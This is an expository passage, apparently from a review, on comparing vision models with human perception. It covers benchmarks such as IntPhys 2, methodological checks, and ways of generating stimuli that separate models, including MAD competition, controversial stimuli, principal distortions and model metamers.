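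The team then tested the networks, without further training, on 1,024 images made with the 3D program Blender. Each showed two objects on a table in a sunlit room, with random textures on the table and background. The objects were turned to random angles, and one could partly hide the other. Guessing would score 50%.

| Earlier training | Number of images in earlier training | New images of flat shapes | Photorealistic images |
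|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet | 14.2 million | 97.5% | 53.0% |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 98.0% | 52.4% |
| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6% | 50.9% |
| None | 0 | 80.5% | 49.9% |

This difference did not appear with the flat shapes, on which DINOv2 did slightly better than CLIP. CLIP had trained on more images than the others and had also learned to match them with text, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

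A network that scores 50% may also be applying too strict a standard of sameness. Two copies of a mug at different angles never look identical, so such a network would answer "different" every time and be right on exactly half the images. Separate scores for "same" and "different" images would reveal this.

Later models do well on harder versions of the abstract task. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two images with the same pattern, such as small, large, small. The models then chose between an image that repeated the pattern with new shapes and one that reused the old shapes in a different pattern. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image with the same pattern every time. GPT-5.4-mini chose it 32% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 43%, but these rates rose to 83% and 100% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.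 When the shared relation was equality of number, GPT-5.4 chose the image with the same relation 82.5% of the time.

These models are already several months old. All the images were simple shapes, so the results don't show how well the ability transfers to realistic scenes. The closest evidence comes from adding random variation to each object's colour and size. With the most variation, the score of a large version of Google's Gemma 4 fell from about 100% to 92%, while a small version's fell from about 75% to 50%. A photorealistic version of the test would add far more variation.

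### Tracking objects and predicting events

Moving scenes test whether a model keeps track of objects over time. In a typical tracking task, the experimenter briefly marks some of a group of identical balls, lets them all move, and then asks the observer which ones were marked. A network that analyses each frame separately can't do this, because the last frame looks the same whichever balls the experimenter marked.

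Hiding an object for a moment makes the test harder. Peters and Kriegeskorte describe the tunnel effect, in which an object passes behind a screen and comes out a different colour, yet still looks like a single object to many people. An evaluator can render versions in which the object reappears on time or late, in the same colour or a new one, and ask people and models how many objects there were. The answers show how much people and models rely on the object's path and how much on its appearance.

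Other tests ask whether an event is physically possible. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, made 1,416 realistic videos with Unreal Engine, software for building video games. The videos test whether objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and block each other. They come in groups of four, such as a ball rolling down a path that may or may not have a brick in the way:

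| | Ball keeps its course | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| No brick | Possible | Impossible |
| Brick in the way | Impossible | Possible |

A model that considers only the brick, or only the ball's course, will be right half the time. It has to combine the two.

People rated how plausible each video was. Some models answered a question about it. Others predicted the next part of the video, and Bordes and colleagues used the size of the prediction error as a measure of surprise. They took the idea from research on infants, which measures how long a child looks at an impossible event. These were the results, again with 50% for guessing:

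| | IntPhys, the simpler original | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% |

The human score comes from a majority vote of three people. If their errors were independent, one person would score about 89%, still far above the models' scores. The models also had an advantage, because Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result from several runs.

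The new videos are more realistic, but they also have moving cameras and hide objects for longer, and any of these changes could have contributed to the fall from 98% to 54%. Visual detail is unlikely to explain V-JEPA 2's low score, since it scored 54% on the plainest scenes and 59% on the most realistic ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the most realistic scenes, scoring 54% compared with 64% on the plainest. To measure the effect of realism alone, an evaluator would have to render the same events in plain and realistic styles.

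In 2026, researchers also looked for the missing information inside such networks. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* trained classifiers on the features of seven video networks and a simpler image-compression model, which correctly classified roughly 55% to 68% of IntPhys 2 videos. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, classifiers using V-JEPA 2's features identified a video's appearance (one of four types) 98% of the time, but distinguished possible from impossible events only 58% of the time. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so the gap does not measure how much information the features contain about each.

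*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntPhys-X, a newer benchmark that requires observers to use both picture and sound. In the basic tasks, the observer matches a sound to the video of the same event, or a video to its sound. On these tasks, the team's own model, JEP-AV, averaged 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon averaged 65.3%. People scored between 84% and 99% across the benchmark's tasks, and the best model for each task scored more than 20 points lower on average.

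### Exploring a simulated room

In these tests the experimenter decides what the observer sees. In a simulated room, the observer's own movements decide it.

In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) used a simulated room to give networks roughly the visual experience of a newly hatched chick. In the original experiment, each chick spent its first week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees on a display wall. In the second week, one wall showed this object and the opposite wall showed an unfamiliar one. The chicks spent more time near the familiar object in 79% of trials when it appeared from the old angle and in 69% when it appeared from new angles.

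Lee and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a game engine and recorded 10,000 images for each object and range of angles as a simulated agent moved around. Networks trained on these images without labels recognised the objects about as well as the chicks. But the comparison favoured the networks, because the researchers then fitted a classifier to labelled images of both objects, whereas the chicks had no labels and had seen only one of the objects. The agent also moved at random, while a chick can choose where to go and what to look at.

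Villar-Corrales and colleagues' AVNav-Bench tests whether world models can reach a place shown in an image or the source of a sound. These models predict how a scene will change after each possible movement and use the predictions to choose a route. For goals more than nine seconds away, the team's own model succeeded 39.6% of the time with images and 19.1% with sounds, while the best competing models reached 26.9% and 5.0%. These figures compare AI systems only with each other, so an evaluator would also need to record people in the same rooms to find out whether any of the systems navigates as people do.

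### Continuous behaviour

A button press records a person's decision but little about how they reached it, while continuous recordings of the eyes, head and body also show what information they looked for and when. At the Vision Sciences Society's 2026 symposium *What makes a task naturalistic?*, Kathryn Bonnen described measuring people's gaze as they walked over rough ground. They looked from one foothold to the next and occasionally looked ahead to check the route. A test that recorded only the route would not distinguish these people from a model that chose the same route without checking any footholds.

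Continuous behaviour is harder to score because every movement changes the next view. If one person turns left at a door and another turns right, they no longer see the same stimulus. The evaluator can replay one person's views to the model and ask it to predict that person's next movement. This keeps the input equal but doesn't show how errors build up. A model that predicts each of 20 turns with 95% accuracy would complete the person's whole route 36% of the time. Alternatively, the model can control its own agent, and the evaluator can compare overall measures, such as time taken or how often the agent looks at the floor, with people's. But a model might match people's averages with a different strategy.

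Evaluators can also overestimate how much data they have. Cadieu and colleagues note that people typically move their eyes every 200 to 250 milliseconds. An eye tracker that takes 1,000 measurements a second will produce 60,000 in a minute, but they cover only 240 to 300 looks. An evaluator who treats every measurement as independent will find differences that aren't real. It is safer to estimate uncertainty by resampling people, keeping each person's measurements together.

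Even the noise ceiling is hard to estimate, because this requires several responses to the same stimulus. Showing one person's journey to others as a film would provide those responses, but the viewers would have no control over the journey. Jody Culham reported at the symposium that playing a video game engages different brain regions from a control task with the same images and hand movements. Constantin Rothkopf proposed modelling each person's choices from moment to moment, including their uncertainty about the scene and the variability of their movements. Rothkopf has applied such models to navigation, pouring coffee and catching a ball.

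### Checking for rendering artefacts

A renderer can leave traces that reveal the correct answer. Suppose an experimenter makes impossible videos by joining the first half of one rendering to the second half of another, and leaves the possible videos uncut. The fine grain of the image may change at the join, and a model could identify the impossible videos from this change rather than from the violation of physics. Arranging the videos in groups of four would not help, because only the impossible ones would contain a join. The experimenter should cut and join the possible videos too, then check that a small classifier trained on the grain alone performs at chance.

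Rendering the same event more than once provides another check. Bordes and colleagues include five test scenes in three versions, with small differences such as drifting clouds. If a model's prediction error varies as much between two versions of the same event as between possible and impossible events, its score is weak evidence about its grasp of physics. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* measures the error only where and when the violation is visible, so error from a moving cloud elsewhere in the scene can't count as surprise at the event.

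*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* describes a benchmark of paired videos that look almost the same but have opposite answers to the same question. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos, so guessing each yes-or-no answer at random would score 25%, and always giving the same answer would score zero.

### Checking the number of objects

Rendering more images takes much less work than finding or building more 3D objects, so test sets often have many images of few objects, and it is easy to overestimate how much evidence they contain. If a model is right on 80% of HvM's 5,760 images, treating the images as independent gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. But if the model's accuracy varies across the 64 objects with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is about 1.9 points, and rendering four times as many images of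 each object would barely reduce it.

When a test set contains many images of only a few objects, the evaluator should estimate uncertainty by resampling objects instead of images. The 1,024 photorealistic images of Lepori and colleagues, for example, contain only 16 different objects. CLIP's lead was too large to be explained by the small number of objects, but its accuracy on other objects could differ from 93.9% by several points.

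### Checking against photographs

Choosing backgrounds independently of the objects stops a model from using the background to identify the object, but it can produce strange images. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) points out that some boats and tables in the HvM images float above a landscape. One network did nearly as well as people on the most varied of these images, but this may not show that it can cope with changes of viewpoint. In another study, networks that were right on 70% to 80% of ordinary photographs became much less accurate when objects appeared from slightly unusual angles.

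An evaluator can check whether a result from rendered images holds for photographs by buying some of the objects, photographing them from the same angles, and showing both sets of images to the same people and models. If the result holds, the models should rank in the same order on both sets and make errors on the same items. If they don't, the evaluator can render the objects again in plausible settings, with matching light and shadows, to see whether the implausible settings in the original renders caused the difference.

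### Pictures and real objects

Even a perfect photograph is flat, and people can't pick up the objects it shows. In *The Treachery of Images* (2021), Snow and Culham reviewed evidence that people respond differently to real objects than to pictures of them. People remember real objects better than photographs or drawings of them. When people judge which way a spoon points, real objects nearby distract them more than pictures do. This extra distraction disappears if the objects are out of reach or behind a transparent barrier. The barrier hardly changes what people see, so the effect must depend on being able to reach the object.

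Many evaluations of vision models use similarity. In another study, people arranging objects by similarity grouped pictures by where the objects are usually found, virtual 3D objects by size, shape and weight, and real objects by both kinds of property. However, people moved the pictures with a mouse and the other objects with their hands, which may explain some of the difference.

Virtual reality only partly solves the problem. A headset's screen stays at a fixed distance, so the eyes focus at that distance while converging on objects that appear nearer or farther away. People also still know the objects aren't there.

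Snow and Culham suggest testing any substitute against reality. If people respond to both in the same way, researchers can keep using the substitute. If not, researchers need to find out whether better equipment would remove the difference or whether the difference reveals something about perception. Snow and Culham expect pictures to work well for studying early vision, and perhaps object recognition, but less well for studying brain areas that guide action.

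Comparing real objects with pictures can be fairly simple. In one experiment, people saw snacks on a turntable in some trials and closely matched pictures on a sliding monitor in others. They wore glasses that turned opaque to control how long they could look.

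## Generating stimuli on which models disagree

An evaluator who photographs or renders stimuli has to guess which ones will make the models' predictions differ. If the models are image-computable, an algorithm can search for those stimuli instead. It starts from an image, computes each model's prediction, and repeatedly changes the pixels to make the predictions differ more.

### Holding one model constant

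In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) proposed using this kind of search to compare models that sum up a stimulus in one number, such as its contrast or how good it looks. They wanted to make better use of the few images an experiment can show.

One method for comparing two models of perceived contrast holds one model's rating constant while changing a stimulus to make the other model's rating as high as possible, then as low as possible. People compare the two resulting stimuli. If they can easily see which has more contrast, the model with the constant rating is wrong, because it rated the two as equal. The evaluator then swaps the models' roles and repeats the test.

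Wang and Simoncelli illustrate this with a bright square on a darker background. One model takes perceived contrast to be the difference in luminance (the amount of light) between the square and the background. The other divides this difference by the luminance of the background. Suppose the screen can show luminances from 10 to 100, and the search starts with a square of 60 on a background of 30:

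| | Background | Square | Difference | Ratio of difference to background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting stimulus | 30 | 60 | 30 | 1 |
| Same difference, highest ratio | 10 | 40 | 30 | 3 |
| Same difference, lowest ratio | 70 | 100 | 30 | 0.43 |
| Same ratio, largest difference | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| Same ratio, smallest difference | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 |

If the ratio model is right, people will nearly always see more contrast in the square of 40 on 10 than in the square of 100 on 70, and will have to guess when comparing the two stimuli with a ratio of 1. If they see a clear difference in both comparisons, both models are wrong.

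With only two luminances to vary, the evaluator could just as well test a grid of combinations. A photograph has thousands or millions of pixels, so a grid is impossible and a search becomes worthwhile.

### Two measures of image quality

Wang and Simoncelli compared two measures of how much a distorted photograph differs from the original. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared difference at each pixel. SSIM, the engineering measure mentioned earlier, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches. SSIM had already matched people's ratings better than MSE on a database of 779 distorted photographs, but these covered only five types of distortion.

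The search starts from a photograph with random noise added. To raise SSIM without changing MSE, the algorithm first works out two directions, g_SSIM and g_MSE, in which changing the pixels would raise each measure fastest. It then removes from g_SSIM the part that lies along g_MSE:

$$g = g_{\text{SSIM}} - \frac{g_{\text{SSIM}}\cdot g_{\text{MSE}}}{g_{\text{MSE}}\cdot g_{\text{MSE}}}\;g_{\text{MSE}}$$

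The procedure takes a small step in direction g, makes a small correction to return MSE to its starting value, and repeats until SSIM stops rising. Stepping in the opposite direction gives the picture with the lowest SSIM.

The researchers used ten photographs and ten noise levels to make 200 pairs of pictures, each pair equal in either MSE or SSIM. Five people, one of them an author, saw every pair twice next to the original and chose the picture that looked better. At low noise levels they could only guess. At medium and high levels, they agreed much more often on pairs with equal MSE than on pairs with equal SSIM, so SSIM was the better measure.

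SSIM also had clear faults. At high noise levels, the five people gave quite different answers about the pairs with equal SSIM. An average near 50% there doesn't show that the pictures looked equally good, because some people may have strongly preferred one picture while others strongly preferred the other. An evaluator who uses this method should therefore look at each person's answers as well as the average.

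The search can also stop too early, at a picture that only a larger change could improve. If people can't tell a pair apart, the constant model may be right or the search may have failed. A visible difference is evidence against the constant model even if the search stopped early. plenoptic's *MAD Competition Usage* is a tutorial for running the method with existing software.

### A score for disagreement about labels

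Object-recognition models give each image a label, such as "cat" or "horse", instead of a single quantity. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) extended the idea to these models. Its algorithm creates an image to which two models confidently give different labels. People can't agree with both models, so their answers are evidence against at least one.

Engineers had long made adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network. To do so, they usually have to assume that the alteration is too small to change the correct answer. A controversial image needs no such assumption, because the algorithm only has to make the models disagree, and people supply the answer afterwards. The method works as follows:

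1. Calibrate the models. Many networks are overconfident, and their probabilities must add up to 100% across the labels, although an image can look like two digits or none. Golan and colleagues gave every label its own probability between 0 and 1. For the digit models, they then adjusted two numbers per model to make these probabilities fit the correct labels of ordinary digits as well as possible. This changes how confident a model is but not which label it ranks highest.
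2. Choose two models, A and B, and a label for each, such as 7 for A and 3 for B.
3. Define the disagreement score of an image x as the smallest of four numbers:

$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(7),\;1-p_A(3),\;p_B(3),\;1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

4. Start with an image of random noise.
5. Work out how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, change the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeat until it stops improving.
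6. If the score is below 0.85, start again from different noise, up to five times in all. Discard the image if the best score is still below 0.75.

The score is high only if A detects a 7 and no 3 while B detects a 3 and no 7. With invented probabilities, a search might go like this:

| | Noise | Partway | Final image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's probability of 7 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 1 − A's probability of 3 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
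| B's probability of 3 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 1 − B's probability of 7 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Score | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

Partway through the search, model A detects both digits. The average of the four numbers is already 0.74, but the smallest is 0.40, so the search concentrates on removing whatever model A detects as a 3. With a strict minimum, only one of the four numbers would guide each step, so the algorithm uses a smooth approximation to the minimum and sharpens it in three stages.

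If people who see the final image give a 3 an average probability of 70% and a 7 only 5%, the result strongly favours B. If they give both digits 5%, both models are wrong, which can happen because the score doesn't require the image to look like anything to a person.

Golan and colleagues say that expected information gain would be the ideal basis for the search, but that it is hard to apply to complex networks without strong assumptions.

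### Nine models of digit recognition

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Most of the nine models were discriminative, meaning they learn only to map images to labels. Two were generative, meaning they model what images of each digit look like and pick the digit that best accounts for the image. One of these, analysis by synthesis, has a small network for each digit. The other measures how close an image is, pixel by pixel, to the training examples of each digit. Another model, a network, scores how well it can redraw the image as each digit. Two other networks were adversarially trained, meaning they were trained on images altered to cause errors.

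The algorithm attempted 90 images for each of the 36 pairs of models, one for every ordered pair of digits. Golan and colleagues chose 20 per pair, targeting every digit equally often, and added 100 ordinary digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in each of the 820 images. These are the average correlations between people's ratings and the probabilities from five of the models:

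| | All images | Controversial | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis by synthesis | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Network that redraws the image | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Comparison with training examples | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Better adversarially trained network | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Standard discriminative network | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Analysis by synthesis performed best overall, but its score was still significantly below the lower bound of the noise ceiling. The paper plots the ceiling but doesn't give its value, so readers can only estimate the size of the gap from the graph.

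The two generative models were the worst of the nine on ordinary digits. Analysis by synthesis came first overall partly because 88% of the images were controversial. When Golan and colleagues resampled their data to simulate other mixtures of images, the model came first only if the vast majority were controversial. The overall ranking depended on a proportion the experimenters chose, so the separate scores for each type of image are more informative than the total.

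When the algorithm generated images on which two standard discriminative networks disagreed, it usually produced patterns in which people could see no digit, although each network confidently detected one. When the disagreement was between a discriminative network and either a generative model or the network that redraws the image, people could almost always see the digit that the discriminative network had missed.

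One discriminative network still detected digits in meaningless patterns even though it had also trained on scrambled digits, letters and patches of photographs. This suggests that the discriminative networks didn't fail only because most of them had never seen an image without a digit. Golan and colleagues also gave a discriminative model a separate network for each digit, built classifiers on features learned from photographs, and started the search from real digits instead of noise. None of these changes removed the advantage of analysis by synthesis, but the team judged the last three by looking at the images, without collecting new ratings.

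### Small colour photographs

Digits are simple and, unlike most things people see, are produced by human hand movements. The second experiment therefore used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. Analysis by synthesis reportedly does not work on these photographs, so the seven candidates instead included a hybrid model that had learned both to label photographs and to estimate how likely an image is.

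Two groups of 30 people each saw 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary photographs. The researchers generated new controversial images for the second group, and the results were almost identical. These are the correlations for five of the models:

| | All images | Controversial | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid model | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Better adversarially trained network | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
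| Network pretrained on a larger photo collection | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Hybrid's architecture, trained only to label | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Comparison with training examples | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The hybrid model performed best overall, but no model reached the lower bound of the noise ceiling. The hybrid was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks on controversial images alone. The pretrained network did best on ordinary photographs, whereas a correct model of human recognition should do best on both kinds of image.

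Golan and colleagues suggest that people may recognise objects partly by generative inference, as the best-performing models do. Their best evidence is that the hybrid did much better than a network with the same architecture trained only to label images. But the hybrid also refines its answer in 20 steps, so training may not explain the whole difference. Being generative is also not enough for a model to do well, since the model that compares images with its training examples is generative and came last.

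The ratings also depended on the instructions. In a pilot, some people gave zero to every category for any image that was not a photograph. The researchers then told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, and offered a five-dollar bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise. This produced usable data, but the ratings reflect what people can find when told to look for something, which may differ from what they would report unprompted.

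### The cost of searching, and a cheaper alternative

For digits, the algorithm estimated the effect of each pixel by making the pixel slightly lighter and then slightly darker, because the analysis-by-synthesis model finds its answer through an internal search that has no simple formula for its gradient. A digit has 784 pixels, so estimating all their effects once takes 1,568 evaluations of each model. One image shown in the paper took 373 steps, or nearly 600,000 evaluations per model. For photographs, the algorithm calculated the effects of all the pixels at once by working backwards through the network, which takes far less computation.

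The number of images also grows quickly. Nine models and ten labels give 3,240 combinations, but 20 models and 1,000 labels would give about 190 million. Golan and colleagues suggest generating images for only a sample of the combinations.

An evaluator can also pick controversial images from an existing collection. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) starts from a large set of unlabelled images and selects those on which classifiers disagree most. The evaluator only has to run the models, not inspect their internals, and people need to label only the selected images. But this method can find only disagreements on images in the collection, and Golan and colleagues expect informative errors on natural images to become rarer as models improve.

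### Optimising a whole set of faces

Labels are no help when people rank pairs of faces by similarity. A pair's place in the ranking depends on the other pairs in the trial, so the algorithm has to optimise the set as a whole. In their 2022 face study, Golan and colleagues did this by asking how well the planned analysis would identify each model if that model had produced the responses:

$$U=\sum_m p(m)\,f\big(r_{\text{same}}(m)-r_{\text{rival}}(m)\big),\qquad f(x)=-e^{-10x}$$

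Here p(m) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to model m before the experiment. One trained copy of model m supplies simulated responses. The term r_same is the correlation between these responses and the predictions of another copy of m, and r_rival is their highest correlation with any other model's predictions.

The function f makes the search concentrate on models that the analysis would confuse. Its value is −2.72 when the correct model trails its best rival by 0.1 and −1 when they tie, so closing that gap raises the objective by 1.72. Increasing a lead from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the objective by less than 0.05. In simulations, using f led to more correct identifications than adding up the leads.

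Any of the 16 layers in each network could be the best match to people. Treating every layer as a separate model might have used up much of the set on telling neighbouring layers of the same network apart. The full version of the objective therefore takes each layer in turn as the source of the responses, and compares the best-matching layer of the same network with the best-matching layer of any other network. Guo and colleagues later optimised sets of faces too, and the only layers that remained hard to tell apart belonged to the same network.

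The search adjusts the 398 numbers that set each face's shape and skin texture in the Basel Face Model, rather than the pixels directly. It keeps each number within two standard deviations of the average face. The algorithm works out which adjustments help by tracing their effects through the renderer and the networks, so both must be differentiable, meaning that small changes in the input have a calculable effect on the output. An evolutionary search, which tries random variations and keeps the best, could avoid that requirement.

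At every step, the algorithm runs 12 networks on 144 faces, each in ten slightly shifted and rescaled versions. That is 17,280 network evaluations per step, for up to 1,000 steps. Golan and colleagues used eight graphics processors, two for rendering and six for the networks.

The network that performed best on the resulting faces had learned inverse rendering, which means working out the shape, texture, pose and lighting that produced a picture. It also performed best on a second set, optimised from different starting faces. However, it had trained on faces from the same software that generated the test faces, and Golan and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions favoured it.

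The objective requires each model to make fixed predictions, so the evaluator can include a model with a flexible readout only after estimating the readout's weights. Refitting those weights to the new responses may remove differences between models that the search created.

### Small distortions of one image

Models can agree on how similar the images in a large set are to one another and still respond differently to small changes in any one of them. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) looks for the two small distortions of an image that best separate any number of models.

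They define a model's sensitivity to a distortion ε as the size of the change it causes in the model's responses, relative to noise. If every unit has the same amount of independent Gaussian noise, this is

$$d(\epsilon)=\sqrt{\epsilon^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\epsilon}$$

where the matrix J gives the effect of each pixel on each unit. For each of N models, the method takes the logarithm of the ratio between its sensitivities to the two distortions. It then chooses the distortions that spread these values as widely as possible:

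$$\max_{\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(\ell_n-\bar{\ell})^2,\qquad \ell_n=\log\frac{d_n(\epsilon_1)}{d_n(\epsilon_2)}$$

Suppose model A is four times as sensitive to ε₁ as to ε₂, model B is equally sensitive to both, and model C is four times as sensitive to ε₂ as to ε₁. The natural logarithms of these sensitivity ratios are 1.39, 0 and −1.39, and the objective is 3.84. If all three models had the same ratio, the objective would be zero. Doubling all of a model's responses wouldn't change the objective, because the ratio would stay the same.

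An experimenter can measure the same ratio in people by making each distortion stronger until they notice it. Someone who notices ε₁ at strength 2 and ε₂ only at strength 6 is three times as sensitive to ε₁ as to ε₂. The logarithm of this ratio is 1.10, which is closest to model A's value.

This method requires much less human testing than earlier ones. Berardino and others measured people's thresholds for the distortions each model predicts to be most and least noticeable, which takes 40 distortions for 20 models. A method by Zhou and others finds two distortions for each pair of models, so it would take 380. Feather and colleagues' method needs two per round. After each round, the experimenter can drop the models that match people least well and compute two new distortions for the rest. If each round removed half the models, 16 candidates would take about eight distortions.

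The distortions are also practical to compute. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the matrix JᵀJ has about 23 billion entries, but the algorithm needs only its product with each distortion. Feather and colleagues ran 2,500 steps per image for most comparisons, and the computation in each step is proportional to the number of models.

Feather and colleagues first applied the method to four models of early vision that differ in how they adjust to brightness and contrast. For each model, they scaled the two distortions until the model was equally sensitive to both. For two of the models, one distortion was obvious and the other invisible, so these models matched human vision poorly. The most complete model and, more surprisingly, the simplest one did better. Earlier threshold measurements had also favoured the most complete model, but Feather and colleagues relied on visual inspection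 and did not measure anyone's thresholds.

They also compared two networks trained on photographs. Across 100 photographs, AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured areas, while the newer ResNet50 was more sensitive to changes in smooth areas. Nobody has measured which network people resemble in this respect, so the result is a prediction to test and doesn't yet favour either network.

The calculation is exact only for infinitely small distortions, but people can respond only to distortions they can see. If a model's response changes abruptly near the image, its predicted ratio may be wrong for visible distortions. An evaluator can check this by running the models on the distorted images at the strengths people will see. Using two distortions also gives only one ratio per model, and models with the same ratio may still respond differently to other distortions.

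### Models left out of the search

Searching for stimuli on which models disagree can expose faults only in the models included in the search. If people's judgments match model B's rather than model A's, B is better on those images, but an omitted model might be better than both.

Models left out of the search also have an unfair advantage if the evaluator scores them on the resulting images. Suppose models A, B and C are equally good. Each matches people on 80% of images that target other models, but only on 40% of images that target it. If the algorithm searches only for images on which A and B disagree, A and B will each score 40%, while C will score 80% because none of the images target it. With equal numbers of images for the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C, each model would score 53%.

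Golan and colleagues balanced their 2020 experiments in this way, making each digit model a target in 160 of the 720 controversial images. To add a new model to the ranking, an evaluator has to go beyond the published test, generating additional images that set the new model against the existing ones and collecting human responses to them.

The choice of candidate models can also change which differences a search finds. When Feather and colleagues added versions of AlexNet and ResNet50 trained on pictures with altered textures, the distortions still separated the two architectures. When they instead added adversarially trained versions, the distortions separated the models mainly by type of training and only secondarily by architecture. An evaluator who wants to test a theory about architecture should therefore keep the training the same across candidates, or compute separate distortions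 for each type of training.

### Guarding against quirks of one copy

A search that uses one trained copy of each model may find images on which the models disagree because of a copy's random starting weights. Golan and colleagues list this as a limitation of the 2020 experiments, which used a single trained copy of each model. A copy that makes unusual predictions will score lower even if the theory behind the model is sound.

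Suppose an evaluator is choosing between two sets of faces and has two copies of model A:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between A's first copy and B | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between A's two copies | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Apparent advantage of A with one copy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Advantage of A with two copies | 0.05 | 0.40 |

With only one copy of model A, set 1 looks better because A predicts its own simulated responses perfectly (a correlation of 1). But A's second copy disagrees with the first almost as much as B does, so we would learn little about models A and B in general from responses to set 1. Set 2 is the better choice because the copies of A agree with each other and differ from B.

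The 2022 objective includes this safeguard because r_same always compares two different copies. In the recovery test described earlier, the simulated people came from a third copy of each network, so a set that relied on quirks of the first two would have done badly. More copies would give better protection but would require more training and more computation at every step.

An evaluator could protect the label method similarly, by requiring every copy of model A to detect a 7 and every copy of model B to detect a 3. The evaluator would then test the finished images on copies that the search did not use. Feather and colleagues ran a related check with three copies each of AlexNet and ResNet50. The distortions still separated the architectures and looked much like those from single copies.

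Copies of a model may also be useful when people disagree with each other. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte suggest treating each copy as the counterpart of one person and comparing the spread of answers across copies with the spread across people. A model would then have to predict how much people differ as well as their average answer.

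## Generating stimuli from one model's responses

An evaluator with only one candidate model can't search for disagreements between models, but can still generate images that test it. The evaluator can generate an image that produces the same model response as a photograph, then ask people whether they see the same thing in both. The evaluator can also generate the image that, according to the model, should make a particular neuron fire most, then record that neuron's response.

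### Matching a layer's responses

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical, because the eye has only three types of colour receptor and both mixtures excite them equally. Vision scientists call such stimuli metamers. Models have metamers too, because they also discard information. A network that recognises dogs should ignore which way a dog is facing, but it may also ignore differences that matter to people. Generating model metamers can uncover these differences even if nobody has thought to test for them.

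Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the large comparison on which later studies build. (Feather also led the 2024 work on small distortions.) Their algorithm works like this:

1. Run a photograph through the model and record the activity A of every unit in one layer.
2. Start a new image from random noise, so that the search doesn't favour any kind of object.
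3. Run the new image through the model, record the layer's activity A′, and compute the normalised distance between the two patterns:

$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

4. Change the pixels in the direction that reduces this distance, as in the search for controversial images. The model's weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 24,000 steps, halving the maximum step size every 3,000.
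6. Keep the image only if its activity matches the photograph's far better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of training images, and if the model gives both images the same label.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the layer has one unit, which adds up their brightness. The reference image has 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, so the unit's response is 1. The search starts from 0.3 and 0.5, where the response is 0.8, and raises both pixels equally until the response is 1 again, at 0.4 and 0.6. The brighter pixel is now on the right, but the response is the same as for the reference, so the model is wrong as an account of how people judge which side is brighter.

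In a network where each layer receives input only from the one before, two stimuli that produce the same responses in one layer also produce the same responses in every later layer, though their responses in earlier layers can differ. An evaluator can therefore generate metamers from each layer in turn to find where the model starts to discard information that people use.

People can notice differences between the two images that are irrelevant to naming an object, whereas most of these networks learned only to name objects. Feather and colleagues therefore asked people what they saw, and didn't require them to find the images indistinguishable. If a model discards only what people ignore when they name things, people should put its metamers in the same category as the originals.

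### What people recognised

The team generated metamers for 400 photographs in 16 categories, such as bears, clocks and trucks. Around 20 people took part in each experiment. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by noise, and then participants clicked on a category. Guessing would be right 6% of the time, and people get about 90% of ordinary photographs right.

The first ten networks had learned to label photographs, and five of them had larger training sets than the rest. For all ten, people recognised metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell layer by layer to near chance at the last ones. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no detectable pattern. The networks recognised these images as easily as the original photographs. People's accuracy also fell at later layers when they tried to identify words in metamers from two networks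 for recognising speech.

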